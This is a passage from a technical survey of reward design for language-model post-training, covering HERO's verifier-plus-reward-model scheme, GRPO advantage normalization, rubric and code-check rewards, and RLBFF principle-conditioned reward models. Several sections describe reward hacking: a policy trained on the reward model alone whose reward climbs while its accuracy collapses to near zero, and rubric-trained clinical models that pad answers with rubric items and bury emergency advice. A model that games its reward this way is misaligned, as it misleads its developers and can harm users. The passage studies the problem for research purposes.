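HERO has the highest average in every row, for both kinds of test. Its lead over the better of its two parts ranges from 1.7 to 9.2 points. On individual test sets, it beats both parts in 34 of 36 cases. Both exceptions are on HardVerify-Math. OctoThinker trained on easy problems scored 28.4 with HERO, 31.6 with the checker and 29.6 with the reward model. Qwen3-4B trained on hard problems scored 59.0 with HERO and 59.2 with the reward model. Neither result is strong evidence against HERO, because the test set has only 250 problems and even the larger gap, 3.2 points, is smaller than its standard error of about 4 points.

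The consistency of HERO's results across two language models is more persuasive than any single gap. HERO's biggest lead, 66.3 against 57.1, comes mainly from HardVerify-Math, where it scored 73.2 and the checker scored 61.0. This 12.2-point gap is about three standard errors, but the standard error reflects only the choice of test problems, and two training runs with the same reward might also differ. The researchers averaged results on the checkable tests over eight seeds, but these appear to be seeds for sampling answers from a trained model, not for repeating the training.

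The training curves also show how noisy a single evaluation can be. All the runs for one language model started from the same checkpoint, but the HERO run began at 72.8% on the MATH500 test and the checker run began at 69.2%.

The results for the reward model alone also appear to contain an error. On Qwen3-4B, its scores after hard and after mixed training are identical on all four checkable tests (79.6, 58.8, 39.9 and 42.1). Somebody probably copied one row into the other. HERO's lead in one of those two rows may therefore be larger or smaller than the table shows.

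#### Why the hard problems were hard

After training on hard problems with the checker alone, Qwen3-4B scored 47.4% on the checkable tests, slightly below its 48.2% before reinforcement learning. Tao and colleagues explain that the checker rarely accepts any answer to these problems, so most groups of rollouts are all marked wrong and provide no learning signal for GRPO.

The selection method doesn't show why the hard problems were hard. They were drawn from problems in a pool of 40,000 whose generated solutions the checker rejected. The checker rejects correct answers in unusual formats as well as wrong answers, so some of these problems may be difficult to solve and others only difficult to check. A reward model could help by recognising correct answers that the checker rejects or by rewarding partial progress on difficult problems, and the results don't separate these two effects.

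#### Faster learning by the checker's own measure

Training with HERO produced a higher pass rate on the checker than training on the checker alone, which suggests that the reward model does more than refine answers the checker already accepts. After 300 steps on easy problems, the checker-only model passed about 63% of the time in training, while the HERO model plateaued at 75% to 78%. HERO's accuracy on MATH500 exceeded 80% by step 30, a level the checker-only model did not reach until around step 300.

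This is strong evidence that the added scores help the model learn and that HERO doesn't simply trade correctness for some other quality. It also fits the idea that the reward model helps by breaking ties.

### Collapse under the reward model alone

Training on the reward model without the checker can fail completely. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps and later passed 40. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and nearly zero at step 150. With mixed problems, accuracy reached about 80% at step 100, then fell to nearly zero by step 150. With two sets of easy-to-check problems, it stayed between 75% and 80%.

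This is extreme over-optimisation, and the reward alone did not reveal it. But the listed settings for Qwen3-4B have a KL coefficient of zero, and a model trained with a KL penalty might have taken much longer to fail.

The collapse is also hard to reconcile with the main results, where the model trained on hard problems with the reward model alone scores 79.6% on MATH500. A collapsed model could not score that well, so the figure must come from an earlier checkpoint or a different run. If the researchers stopped training before the collapse, the table understates the danger of using the reward model alone, because a developer without a reliable test would not know when to stop. The published HERO curves also cover only easy problems, so they don't show how HERO behaves over a long run on hard ones.

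### Which parts of HERO matter?

Several smaller experiments change one part of HERO at a time, using Qwen3-4B and easy-to-check problems. Their "hard-to-verify" column lists 73.2 for the full method, which is its score on HardVerify-Math alone; its average over both hard tests is 66.3. The figure for mixed training, 71.4, also matches HardVerify-Math alone. These comparisons therefore almost certainly rest on that one test of 250 problems, where a score near 70% has a standard error of about 3 points.

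| Reward | Checkable tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Full HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| HERO with a 72B reward model instead of 7B | 62.8 | 71.4 |
| HERO without the per-prompt weight | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| Ordering among rejected responses only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Ordering among accepted responses only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| No ordering by the reward model | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Plain sum, checker weight 0.1 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
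| Plain sum, checker weight 0.5 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Plain sum, checker weight 0.9 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| Checker alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |

Ordering the rejected responses helped about twice as much as ordering the accepted ones. This makes sense for a checker that often rejects correct answers, because the reward model can move those answers towards the top of the rejected group. Ordering the rejected responses may also help on prompts where every attempt fails. Using a reward model ten times larger made no clear difference.

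None of the plain sums was clearly better than the checker alone, which agrees with the Tülu 3 result. Tao and colleagues conclude that a naive combination undermines training, but their sums may have been weak baselines. They report the weight on the checker but not whether they rescaled the reward model's scores first. If they added raw scores, a wrong answer that the reward model scored 1 point above a correct one would cancel the checker's reward at a checker weight of 0.5, and a lead of 0.11 points would be enough at a weight of 0.1. Training on two of the three sums would then be close to training on the reward model alone.

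If they had instead rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1, a checker weight of 0.9 would give accepted responses a reward between 0.9 and 1 and rejected ones between 0 and 0.1, nearly as in HERO. Two such similar rewards would be very unlikely to produce results as different as 55.9 and 62.0. So the sums were probably unscaled, and the experiment provides little evidence about a sum with a well-chosen weight, such as one fitted by the ranking method of Mu and colleagues.

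HERO's range needed tuning too. In training on easy problems, widening it from 0.05 to 0.1 and 0.2 lowered accuracy on the checkable tests from 62.0 to 60.3 and 59.4, the last no better than with no ordering. In mixed training, 0.1 was best at 58.8, while 0.05 gave 56.4, barely above the checker's 56.1. For each kind of training data, the researchers report their main results with the range that scored best on the same tests. This somewhat favours HERO over the checker, which has no range to tune. HERO's lead on HardVerify-Math depends less on the range, and even with the worse one it scored 68.8 against 62.4.

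#### How far would a better checker go?

The reward model helps partly by compensating for the checker's strictness. A developer could instead replace the checker. Tao and colleagues tried this by prompting Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general language model, to grade answers as right or wrong, without a reward model.

In mixed training, this raised accuracy on the hard-to-check tests from 58.9 to 63.3, and HERO reached 64.1. On the checkable tests, it raised accuracy from 56.1 to 58.0, and HERO reached 58.8. The better grader alone thus achieved most of HERO's gain. After training on easy problems, it achieved 5.4 of HERO's 9.2-point gain on the hard-to-check tests and none of the 3.7-point gain on the checkable ones. General Reasoner, a small model trained to verify answers, scored below HERO in every setting and clearly below the prompted grader on the hard-to-check tests after easy or mixed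 training.

HERO still has an advantage, but a developer with a good grader should expect a smaller gain from it than the comparison with a string-matching checker suggests. The natural next experiment is to replace HERO's checker with the prompted grader.

### Does the narrow range survive GRPO?

GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which can undo two of HERO's design choices. The table compares the four responses from the earlier example with four rejected responses that have reward model scores of 5, 3, 1 and −1.

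| Group | HERO rewards | Advantages without division | Advantages with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accepted, two rejected | 1.05, 0.95, 0.05, −0.05 | 0.55, 0.45, −0.45, −0.55 | 1.09, 0.90, −0.90, −1.09 |
| All rejected | 0.05, 0.017, −0.017, −0.05 | 0.05, 0.017, −0.017, −0.05 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

Without division, the all-rejected group has only a small effect, which is the purpose of the narrow range. Division gives the best of four wrong answers a larger advantage than the best correct answer in the mixed group. The width of the range then no longer matters when every response fails, because rewards of ±0.05 and ±0.5 lead to the same advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in the extreme case of two responses, division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Two wrong answers whose rewards differ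 by 0.1 therefore get the same advantages as a right and a wrong answer whose rewards differ by 1.

So if training divides by the standard deviation, the range limits the reward model's influence only in groups with both accepted and rejected responses. When every attempt at a prompt fails, the reward model alone provides the training signal, at full strength. This happens often on hard-to-check problems, which are also the problems on which the reward model caused the collapse.

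The per-prompt weight would cancel out entirely, because multiplying every reward in a group by 2.9 also multiplies the standard deviation by 2.9.

#### What the implementation probably does

Tao and colleagues trained with GRPO in verl, an open-source library, probably with the division on. According to verl's documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, developers who want the variant Dr. GRPO must set an option to "False" to turn the division off, which implies that it is on in ordinary GRPO. The HERO paper lists the learning rate, KL coefficient, clipping limits and many other settings for both language models, but not this one, so only the training code or its configuration could confirm it.

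The results do not settle whether the weight cancelled. With the per-prompt weight, accuracy rose from 60.8 to 62.0 on the checkable tests and from 69.4 to 73.2 on HardVerify-Math. If the weight cancelled, both gains were chance, which is possible because the 3.8-point gain on HardVerify-Math's 250 problems is within one standard error. The weight could also have worked with the division on. The paper's formula multiplies the reward by the weight, but the step is headed "advantage reweighting", and a weight applied to the advantages after the division would not cancel.

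The results on hard problems fit better with the division being on. There, Qwen3-4B trained with HERO scored 56.8 on the checkable tests, close to the 55.1 with the reward model alone and far from the 47.4 with the checker alone. We would expect this if the reward model had its full effect on the many prompts where every attempt failed. Without division, each of those prompts would have had much less influence, although their number might have compensated.

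Other research doesn't settle how much the division matters for HERO. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about one billion parameters on GSM8K. Standard GRPO reached 52.6%, while a version that dropped the division and also treated length differently reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs. The difference between the two methods was about as large as the difference between repeated runs. But answers were scored only as right or wrong, so the division had no small differences in reward to magnify.

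A developer who wants the narrow range to limit the reward model's influence could subtract the mean of each group but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes this option for another training library. If that standard deviation were 0.5, the best response in the all-rejected group would get an advantage of 0.1 instead of 1.34, and the per-prompt weight would affect the update. It is unclear whether this would improve HERO, because its gains may depend on the full-strength updates from failed prompts, even if its designers meant the reward model's influence to be small.

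### A reward model for correctness

The reward model in HERO is AceMath-7B-RM, from *AceMath* (2024). It specialises in mathematics, and Tao and colleagues say it was trained mainly on problems with checkable outcomes. Like the Qwen2.5-Math reward model, it therefore estimates whether an answer is right, not how much people would like it. HERO's reward model and correctness check both estimate correctness but make different mistakes, which makes them much easier to combine than the two parts of Sparrow's reward or of OpenAI's rule-based rewards, which serve different goals.

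The researchers measured how reliably the reward model separates accepted from rejected responses. At one step in training on easy problems, they took groups containing both kinds and calculated the chance that a random accepted response outscores a random rejected one. The median across groups was 92% and the mean 79%, but in 13.7% of groups the chance was between 40% and 60%, close to a coin toss. These figures support having the checker decide between right and wrong. They don't measure how well the reward model orders responses that got the same verdict, which is its actual job in HERO. To measure that, people would have to grade a sample of rejected answers and compare their order with the scores.

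Tülu 3 and HERO differ both in the kind of reward model and in how they combine it with the checker:

| Reward model | Plain sum | Confined to its own range |
|---|---|---|
| General preferences | Worse than the checker alone on GSM8K (Tülu 3) | Tested by neither project |
| Mathematics | About level with the checker alone (HERO's comparison) | Better than the checker alone (HERO) |

For a general chatbot, the untested combination matters most, because a developer might want correct answers first and, among those, the clearest. HERO's formula would allow this without change. But its evaluations score only final answers, so they would not have shown even a large improvement in how clearly the model explains its solutions.

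## Rubric, overall grade and code checks in one reward

HERO needs problems with one correct final answer. A request for a cover letter or a travel plan has no such answer, but it may still contain requirements that a program or a grader can check, such as a word limit or a correct date. These requirements vary by prompt, so the developer has to decide what to check for each prompt and how much the checks should count.

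### Choosing checks to add to a preference score

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a system called RewardAgent that adds up to two checks to a preference score:

R = λ·r + w₁·a₁ + w₂·a₂

Here r is the score from ArmoRM, an existing preference reward model, a₁ is the result of a factuality check, and a₂ is the result of an instruction check. The router, a language model, reads the request and a short description of each check, then decides which checks to run. Any check it doesn't choose is left out of the sum.

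For the instruction check, a language model lists the constraints in the request that code can test, such as a length limit, and writes a short Python program for each. The score a₂ is the share of these constraints that the response meets. The factuality check finds the claims on which a pair of responses differ, gathers evidence from a search engine or from the language model's own knowledge, and gives each response a score between 0 and 1. Checking only the differences requires fewer searches than checking every claim.

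Peng and colleagues set λ and both weights to 1 and leave adjusting them to future work. Because preference scores have no natural unit, equal weights don't guarantee that ArmoRM and the checks have equal influence.

The main test asks how often a reward ranks the better of two responses first. It uses parts of two public benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, where the better response is the more accurate one, and 444 pairs the researchers built themselves, where it is the one that follows every instruction. RewardAgent averaged 72.5% with GPT-4o mini running the checks, compared with 56.5% for ArmoRM alone and 45.9% for GPT-4o mini alone. The next table shows what happened when the researchers replaced a check with a score that GPT-4o mini gave the response directly. (The first row averages the published results for subsets of each test.)

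| Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Instruction pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM alone | 55.7 | 51.9 | 62.9 |
| Direct scores in place of both checks | 55.4 | 58.8 | 58.8 |
| Direct score in place of the factuality check | 54.0 | 52.9 | 73.6 |
| Direct score in place of the instruction check | 74.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 |
| Both checks | 73.1 | 68.2 | 75.5 |
| Both checks, ideal routing | 76.7 | 70.1 | 77.5 |

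Adding direct scores to ArmoRM helped on one test, hurt on another and made no difference on the third. The gains therefore come from the checking procedures, not from adding a second score. Routing also matters, since always choosing the right check raised the JudgeBench score from 52.9% to 73.1% when smaller open models ran the checks.

All of these versions include ArmoRM, so comparing them doesn't show what the preference score contributes. Peng and colleagues suggest that on narrow, well-defined tasks the right check may do better alone.

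They also used the reward for training with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without reinforcement learning. A 7B model wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 requests, and the reward picked the best and worst of each eight. The model trained on RewardAgent's picks beat the one trained on ArmoRM's picks on all seven benchmarks. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the model scored 54.8% before training, 51.6% after training on ArmoRM's picks and 55.3% after training on RewardAgent's. When the responses came instead from a public dataset with four per request, the model trained on RewardAgent's picks won on only four of the seven benchmarks. The hybrid reward probably beats the preference score alone here, mainly on facts and instructions, but its advantage depends on the responses it chooses from.

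### Three scores for every prompt

In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues at Fudan University and China Telecom write a rubric and code checkers for each training prompt in advance, so that every response to a prompt is judged against the same requirements. Instead of a preference reward model, they use an overall score from a prompted grader that doesn't see the rubric.

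GPT-5 writes the rubrics from the prompts alone and gives each criterion a weight of 1, 2 or 3. The researchers instruct it to avoid criteria that a response could satisfy with keywords or length alone. A second model looks for constraints of a few fixed types, such as word counts and required phrases, and turns them into Python checkers. The researchers test each checker by running it once. If it fails, they ask for a new version up to three times, and they drop the checker if it still fails. During training, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B judges the criteria one at a time and separately grades the whole response from 0 to 10.

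Let s_r be the weighted share of rubric points, s_c the share of checkers passed, and s_g the holistic grade divided by 10. The reward is a weighted average:

with checkers: R = (s_r + s_c + α·s_g) / (2 + α)

without checkers: R = (s_r + α·s_g) / (1 + α)

During training, α falls in a straight line from 1 at the start to 0 at step 800, which is about when training ends.

Suppose a prompt asks for a short apology to a customer, and one checker tests the length while another looks for the word "refund". Response A reads very well but is too long. Response B is plainer and passes both checks.

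| | Rubric | Checkers | Holistic | R at the start (α = 1) | R at step 400 (α = 0.5) | R at step 800 (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.67 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Response A has the higher reward at first, but response B has the higher reward from about step 133, even though neither response has changed. This happens because the schedule increases the penalty for breaking a constraint as training goes on.

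All three scores lie between 0 and 1, so their units aren't arbitrary. But the formula still weights some failures oddly. The checkers together count as much as the whole rubric, however many there are. If a prompt has a single checker, failing it lowers the reward by 0.33 at the start and 0.5 at the end. With four checkers, failing one lowers it by 0.08 and later 0.13. Failing a rubric criterion with a tenth of the rubric's weight lowers it by 0.03 and later 0.05. A missing phrase can therefore lower the reward ten times as much as a serious flaw in the content, merely because a program can detect the missing phrase. As with Sparrow's rules, failing any one check matters less when the developer adds more of them.

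Weng and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and multiply the result by 6, but don't divide by the standard deviation. Small differences in reward therefore stay small, which avoids a problem that complicates HERO. In a side experiment with a weaker grader, training improved faster without the division.

### The combination ranks responses better than its parts

Before training, the researchers tested the reward on RewardBench v2, a public benchmark on which a reward has to score the best response to each prompt highest. They ran the test with two graders of different strength, using the same rubrics and checkers for both.

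| Reward | Stronger grader | Weaker grader |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 77.0 | 72.2 |
| Rubric and code | 77.8 | 73.8 |
| Holistic only | 80.0 | 66.3 |
| Holistic and code | 80.7 | 68.3 |
| Rubric and holistic | 84.7 | 76.5 |
| All three | 85.1 | 78.1 |

The holistic score alone beats the rubric alone with the stronger grader, but the rubric leads by almost 6 points with the weaker one, probably because answering a narrow question is easier than judging a whole response. Combining the two beats using either one alone by more than 4 points in both columns.

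Part of that gain may come from averaging, because two noisy judgements of each response produce a better ranking than one, even when both measure the same thing. The researchers don't report averaging two holistic scores, or two rubric scores, which would show how much of the gain comes from averaging alone rather than from combining different kinds of judgement.

Code checks add little to the total score because few prompts in the benchmark have constraints that code can check. In the precise-instructions category, they raise the weaker grader's score from 44.2 to 53.8 and the stronger grader's from 68.3 to 71.0.

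#### A trained preference model with different strengths

Skywork-Reward-V2, a preference reward model with 8 billion parameters, scores 84.1 on the public leaderboard, a point below the full hybrid. On RM-Bench it leads by 92.8 to 91.1. It also needs only one pass over a response, whereas the hybrid calls a larger model once for every criterion. Overall the two are about equally accurate, but they differ sharply by category on RewardBench v2:

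| Category | Skywork | Full hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 79.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.2 | 71.0 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 88.1 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 92.2 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 82.7 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 97.3 |

Each wins three of the six. A preference model that rarely makes the same mistakes as the rubric is an obvious candidate to combine with it, and replacing the holistic score with Skywork's would have been a natural next step.

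### What each part adds in training

Weng and colleagues then trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with different rewards, keeping the prompts, settings and training budget the same. IFEval and IFBench measure how often the model follows checkable instructions. GPT-4.1 grades longer pieces of writing on WritingBench.

| Training reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
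| None (untrained) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 |
| Skywork preference score | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 |
| Rubric and holistic | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 |
| Rubric, holistic and code | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 |

The full hybrid has the best result in every column. It beats the rubric alone by an average of 2.7 points and the preference score alone by an average of 5.7.

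Most of the hybrid reward's gain over the rubric alone comes from the code checkers. Adding the holistic score raised the average by 0.6 points, and adding the checkers raised it by another 2.1. Each figure is an average over three runs, but these appear to be repeated evaluations of one trained model, and repeating the training can change an average by more than 0.6 points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports three training runs with the same rubric reward that averaged 46.0, 45.8 and 44.9 over seven benchmarks. The gain from the holistic score could therefore be chance.

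The gain from code is more credible because it is larger and appears where one would expect it. IFEval rose by 3.5 points, IFBench by 2.0 and WritingBench by 0.9. More than half of the total is therefore on IFEval, which scores the kind of requirement that the checkers rewarded, such as length and required phrases. For a developer who cares mainly about the quality of long answers, the 0.9-point gain on WritingBench is more relevant. The researchers compared the training prompts with the test prompts and removed 27 that overlapped, none of them from IFEval or IFBench.

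In a separate experiment, the researchers took 100 prompts with code-checkable constraints and scored the same 16 responses to each prompt ten times. The top-ranked response met all the constraints 48.0% of the time without code checks and 69.5% of the time with them. In some of the remaining cases, there may have been no response that met every constraint, but in others a good rubric or holistic score probably made up for a failed check, which is possible because the reward is a sum. Code checks also made the reward steadier. Because the grader's verdicts vary, the same response can get a positive advantage in one scoring and a negative one in the next. This happened 18.6% of the time without code checks and 11.8% with them.

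#### A shrinking weight

The schedule makes the holistic score look weaker than it might with a constant weight. On a prompt without checkers, the score's share of the reward is α / (1 + α), which falls from 50% to 0 and averages 31% over the 800 steps. With checkers, it averages 19%. If the run with rubric and holistic score followed the same schedule, as the paper implies, the comparison with the rubric alone measures the effect of a score whose weight fell throughout training.

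The researchers lower the weight of the holistic score during training because responses to a prompt become more alike in overall quality, so the score distinguishes them less well. This doesn't quite justify the schedule. Since this training does not divide by the standard deviation, the holistic scores already have less effect on the advantages as they move closer together within a group. Lowering the weight as well only helps if the remaining differences are mostly noise or favour the wrong responses. Both are possible, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the straight-line schedule with a constant weight or with any of the other ways to vary weights during training.

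#### The pairing nobody trained

The experiment combined the rubric with the holistic score but never with a trained preference score, which the results suggest would have been worth trying. Training with Skywork's score alone raised WritingBench to 58.7, slightly above the rubric's 57.9, while training with the holistic score alone raised it only to 53.2. The holistic score matched the rubric on IFEval, whereas Skywork's score left the model a point below its starting level. However, IFEval is where the rubric and the checkers are strongest.

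Skywork's scores would have needed rescaling first, and a model trained against them for long enough might have exploited their flaws. Both are reasons to run the experiment carefully, but the researchers wanted to do without human preference data, and that may have been reason enough to skip it.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains image generators by combining rubric rewards with a reward model trained on human votes between pictures. The generator won more comparisons against its untrained version as the number of votes used to train the reward model grew from about 10,000 to 100,000 and 500,000. Averaging the weights of generators trained with different rewards also worked better than averaging several checkpoints from one run, which offers a way to combine rewards without adding them up. Whether either result carries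 over to text is an open question, since faults can be harder to notice in a long answer than in a picture.

#### Larger models and human readers

The full hybrid also improved three other models, with up to 30 billion parameters. Over five benchmarks, the four models gained between 4.7 and 8.7 points, but these results compare each model only with itself before training.

Most of these benchmarks rely on automated judges, so the researchers asked three non-experts to compare the 7B model's responses to 150 prompts before and after training, without telling them which was which. By majority vote, the trained model won 50.7% of the comparisons, lost 8.7% and tied the rest. This is good evidence that training improved the responses and not only their scores from automated judges, though it doesn't show which part of the reward caused the improvement.

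The improvement requires more hardware and time. Grading used 16 GPUs, as many as the training itself. Each training step took 449 seconds, compared with 313 with simple rules, even when grading and writing overlapped.

### Why a rubric may need an overall judgement

The 0.6 points gained by adding a holistic score may understate its value, because IFEval, IFBench and WritingBench are not designed to catch the damage that rubric training can do. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures that damage directly, and describes a clinical model that buried the advice to call 911.

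The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, each with around 30 criteria. One grader marked every criterion during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a different grader, evaluated the finished models on HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and training never used, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. All results for trained models are averages over three training runs.

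| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| One overall grade from a grader that reads the rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. All three graders recorded a fall in appropriateness, but its size depends heavily on the grader. It was 8 points instead of 28 with a grader from the same family as the training grader, and 19 points, from a lower starting level, with GPT-5.6-luna. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is nearly as accurate as the average physician when measured against physicians' verdicts, with a balanced F1 score of 0.62 compared with 0.65.

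The training data does not seem to be at fault either. A model trained only to imitate good responses from the same collection scored 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model. With a strong KL penalty, appropriateness fell less, to 49.3, but coverage reached only 28.4, so the model had learned little.

#### What the holistic version tested

In the last row of the table, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the response one grade from 1 to 10. This did clearly better than the weighted sum on both measures. It recovered 10.7 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness, and 18.1 of 33.0 in a larger, 8-billion-parameter model, but both models remained well below their original appropriateness scores.

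In this experiment, the overall grade replaced the weighted sum, so the result does not show whether adding a holistic score to a rubric helps. The grader also saw the criteria, whereas the grader that Weng and colleagues use for the holistic score does not see the rubric. The experiment does show that the same criteria can do less harm when a grader weighs them together than when a formula adds them up. A trained rubric-conditioned reward model would weigh them in a similar way.

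The reward in the third row of the table is closer to a hybrid. It keeps the weighted sum and adds one broad criterion, the same for every question, that the response should answer what was asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This criterion carries between a sixth and a third of the total weight, depending on the question. Adding it raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, with no loss of coverage. Adding it to the version with one overall grade raised appropriateness from 36.7 to 44.1, the highest of these four rewards.

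The researchers are rightly cautious about this criterion because it covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria they then used to test the model, so some gain was to be expected. A preference score would have to produce the same gain without any built-in information about what the test covered.

#### Padding and omissions

Before any training, the researchers also measured how specific edits to an answer change each reward. They used the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. This test, like the ranking check that Mu and colleagues ran on OpenAI's rule-based rewards, takes far less computing than reinforcement learning. The table gives each change in points out of 100.

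| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | One overall grade | Weighted sum plus criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a rubric item without discussing it | +7.3 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −4.5 | −4.6 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.7 |

Rewording an answer should not change its reward, so differences of about a point mean little. The weighted sum raises the reward a lot for adding a name and not at all for restraint. Both overall judgements raise it much less for the name and lower it for the needless test, which explains why they led to more appropriate answers.

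But neither takes off more than about a point when the most important advice is missing. An overall judgement of this kind mostly discourages padding. For essential advice, a developer still needs something stronger, such as a gate on that criterion.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) also targets padding. It measures how much of a response is necessary and factually correct, and combines this precision with rubric coverage in an F1 score. A response with a coverage of 0.9 and a precision of 0.3 would get 0.45, while one with 0.7 on both would get 0.7. A plain average would give them 0.6 and 0.7, so the F1 score penalizes the padded response much more.

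#### The answer depends on the grader and the subject

To test whether a judge without a rubric would have noticed the harm, the researchers showed two graders pairs of anonymous answers, one from the untrained model and one from the model trained on the weighted sum, and asked which was better overall. The percentages exclude ties and cases in which a grader's choice changed when the order was reversed.

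| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In medicine, both graders prefer the untrained model, so adding either one's overall judgement to the reward would probably have counteracted the harm. In science, they disagree almost completely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers the trained model's longer, more complete answers, even though it marks nearly all of them as redundant when it grades redundancy separately. Adding its overall judgement to the reward would have encouraged padding, while adding GPT-5.6-luna's would have discouraged it.

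In writing, both graders prefer the rubric-trained model, and its score on a separate test of appropriateness rose by 16 points. Writing prompts made up more than a third of Weng and colleagues' training data, and none of the data was specifically medical apart from some decision problems about healthcare and education. They also tried to exclude rubric criteria that a response can satisfy by naming things. So the holistic score may have helped little because their rubrics were doing little harm. On medical questions with long checklists, the same score might add far more than 0.6 points, provided its grader does not itself reward length.

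## Reward models that read the criteria

In the previous section's clinical experiment, a grader that read the whole rubric and gave one grade did less damage than a formula that added up the criteria. That grader was an ordinary language model following a prompt. Several research groups have instead trained a reward model to apply the criteria, using preference data or people's written feedback. The model takes as input the prompt, the criteria and one or two responses.

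In conditioning, the reward model takes the criteria c as input along with the prompt x and the response y, so the reward is R = r(x, c, y). The trade-off between the criteria and learned preferences happens inside the trained model, so it has no explicit weight and can differ from prompt to prompt. Sparrow's rule model was a forerunner because it took the text of a rule as input, but DeepMind still added its output to a preference score. Conditioning produces a single score, which avoids having to put separate scores on the same scale. However, the criteria may not affect that score at all, because a model trained to predict preferences might do so quite well while ignoring them.

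### RLBFF: one principle at a time

In *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model at NVIDIA to judge whether a response satisfies a given principle. A principle is a short phrase such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information".

The principles come from people's written comments. In the public dataset HelpSteer3-Feedback, up to three annotators wrote a paragraph about each of two responses to a prompt. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then listed the principles that each comment touched on, quoted the supporting passage, and recorded whether the response satisfied each principle (yes, no or partially). For example, a complaint that some code lacks explanations becomes "includes inline comments: no".

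They then discarded most of the results. To guard against invented evidence, they dropped any principle whose quoted passage did not roughly match the comment. They also removed principles marked "partially" (13.8% of the total), because that could mean 25% or 75%, and those that mentioned "helpfulness", because that is an overall grade. The strictest filter kept a principle only if both other annotators had raised something similar. About 100,000 of 1.2 million principles survived, or 33,000 after merging the three annotators' versions. Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted principles, and their majority verdict agreed with 88.9% of them.

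The agreement filter improved the reward model, but it also favours qualities that everyone notices. Clarity, accuracy and relevance dominate the data, and 55% of the principles are single words. A developer's own rule is likely to be longer and more unusual than most of the training principles.

#### The score and how to change it

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, to answer "Yes" or "No" when given a conversation and a principle. The reward is:

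R = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

The reward is 0 when the probability of "Yes" is 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. It therefore has a natural zero, where "Yes" is no more likely than not, which a preference score lacks. A user can change the criterion by replacing one phrase in the reward model's prompt, so the same model can score politeness in one run and brevity in the next. An ordinary preference reward model has no place to enter such a phrase. Each score takes less than a tenth of a second.

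The reward keeps rising as a response improves. Moving from 99% to 99.9% confidence earns 2.3 points, as much as moving from 50% to 91%. The researchers see this as an advantage because, once all the responses are good, training concentrates on the very best. The log-sigmoid transform described earlier levels off instead, on the grounds that such differences hardly matter to people. With an imperfect reward model, extreme confidence may also come from features that the model overrates, so developers who use this reward should watch for over-optimisation.

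#### Comparison with a plain preference model

The researchers also trained a Bradley-Terry model on similar data, with the same prompts and responses. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, where a reward model has to identify the better of two responses.

| Reward model | Principle at test time | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | None | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Trained on "helpfulness" only | Helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |
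| Trained on many principles | Always "accuracy of information" | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Trained on many principles | Chosen for each category | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The conditioned model leads by 5.1 points on RM-Bench and 7.4 on JudgeBench. On RM-Bench, two thirds of the lead remains when the model uses a single fixed principle, so most of it comes from the training. On JudgeBench, most of the lead depends on choosing a suitable principle for each category of question, which the researchers did by hand. A developer with mixed prompts would need another way to choose. The comments behind the principles also contain more information than a choice between two responses, which may explain part of the lead.

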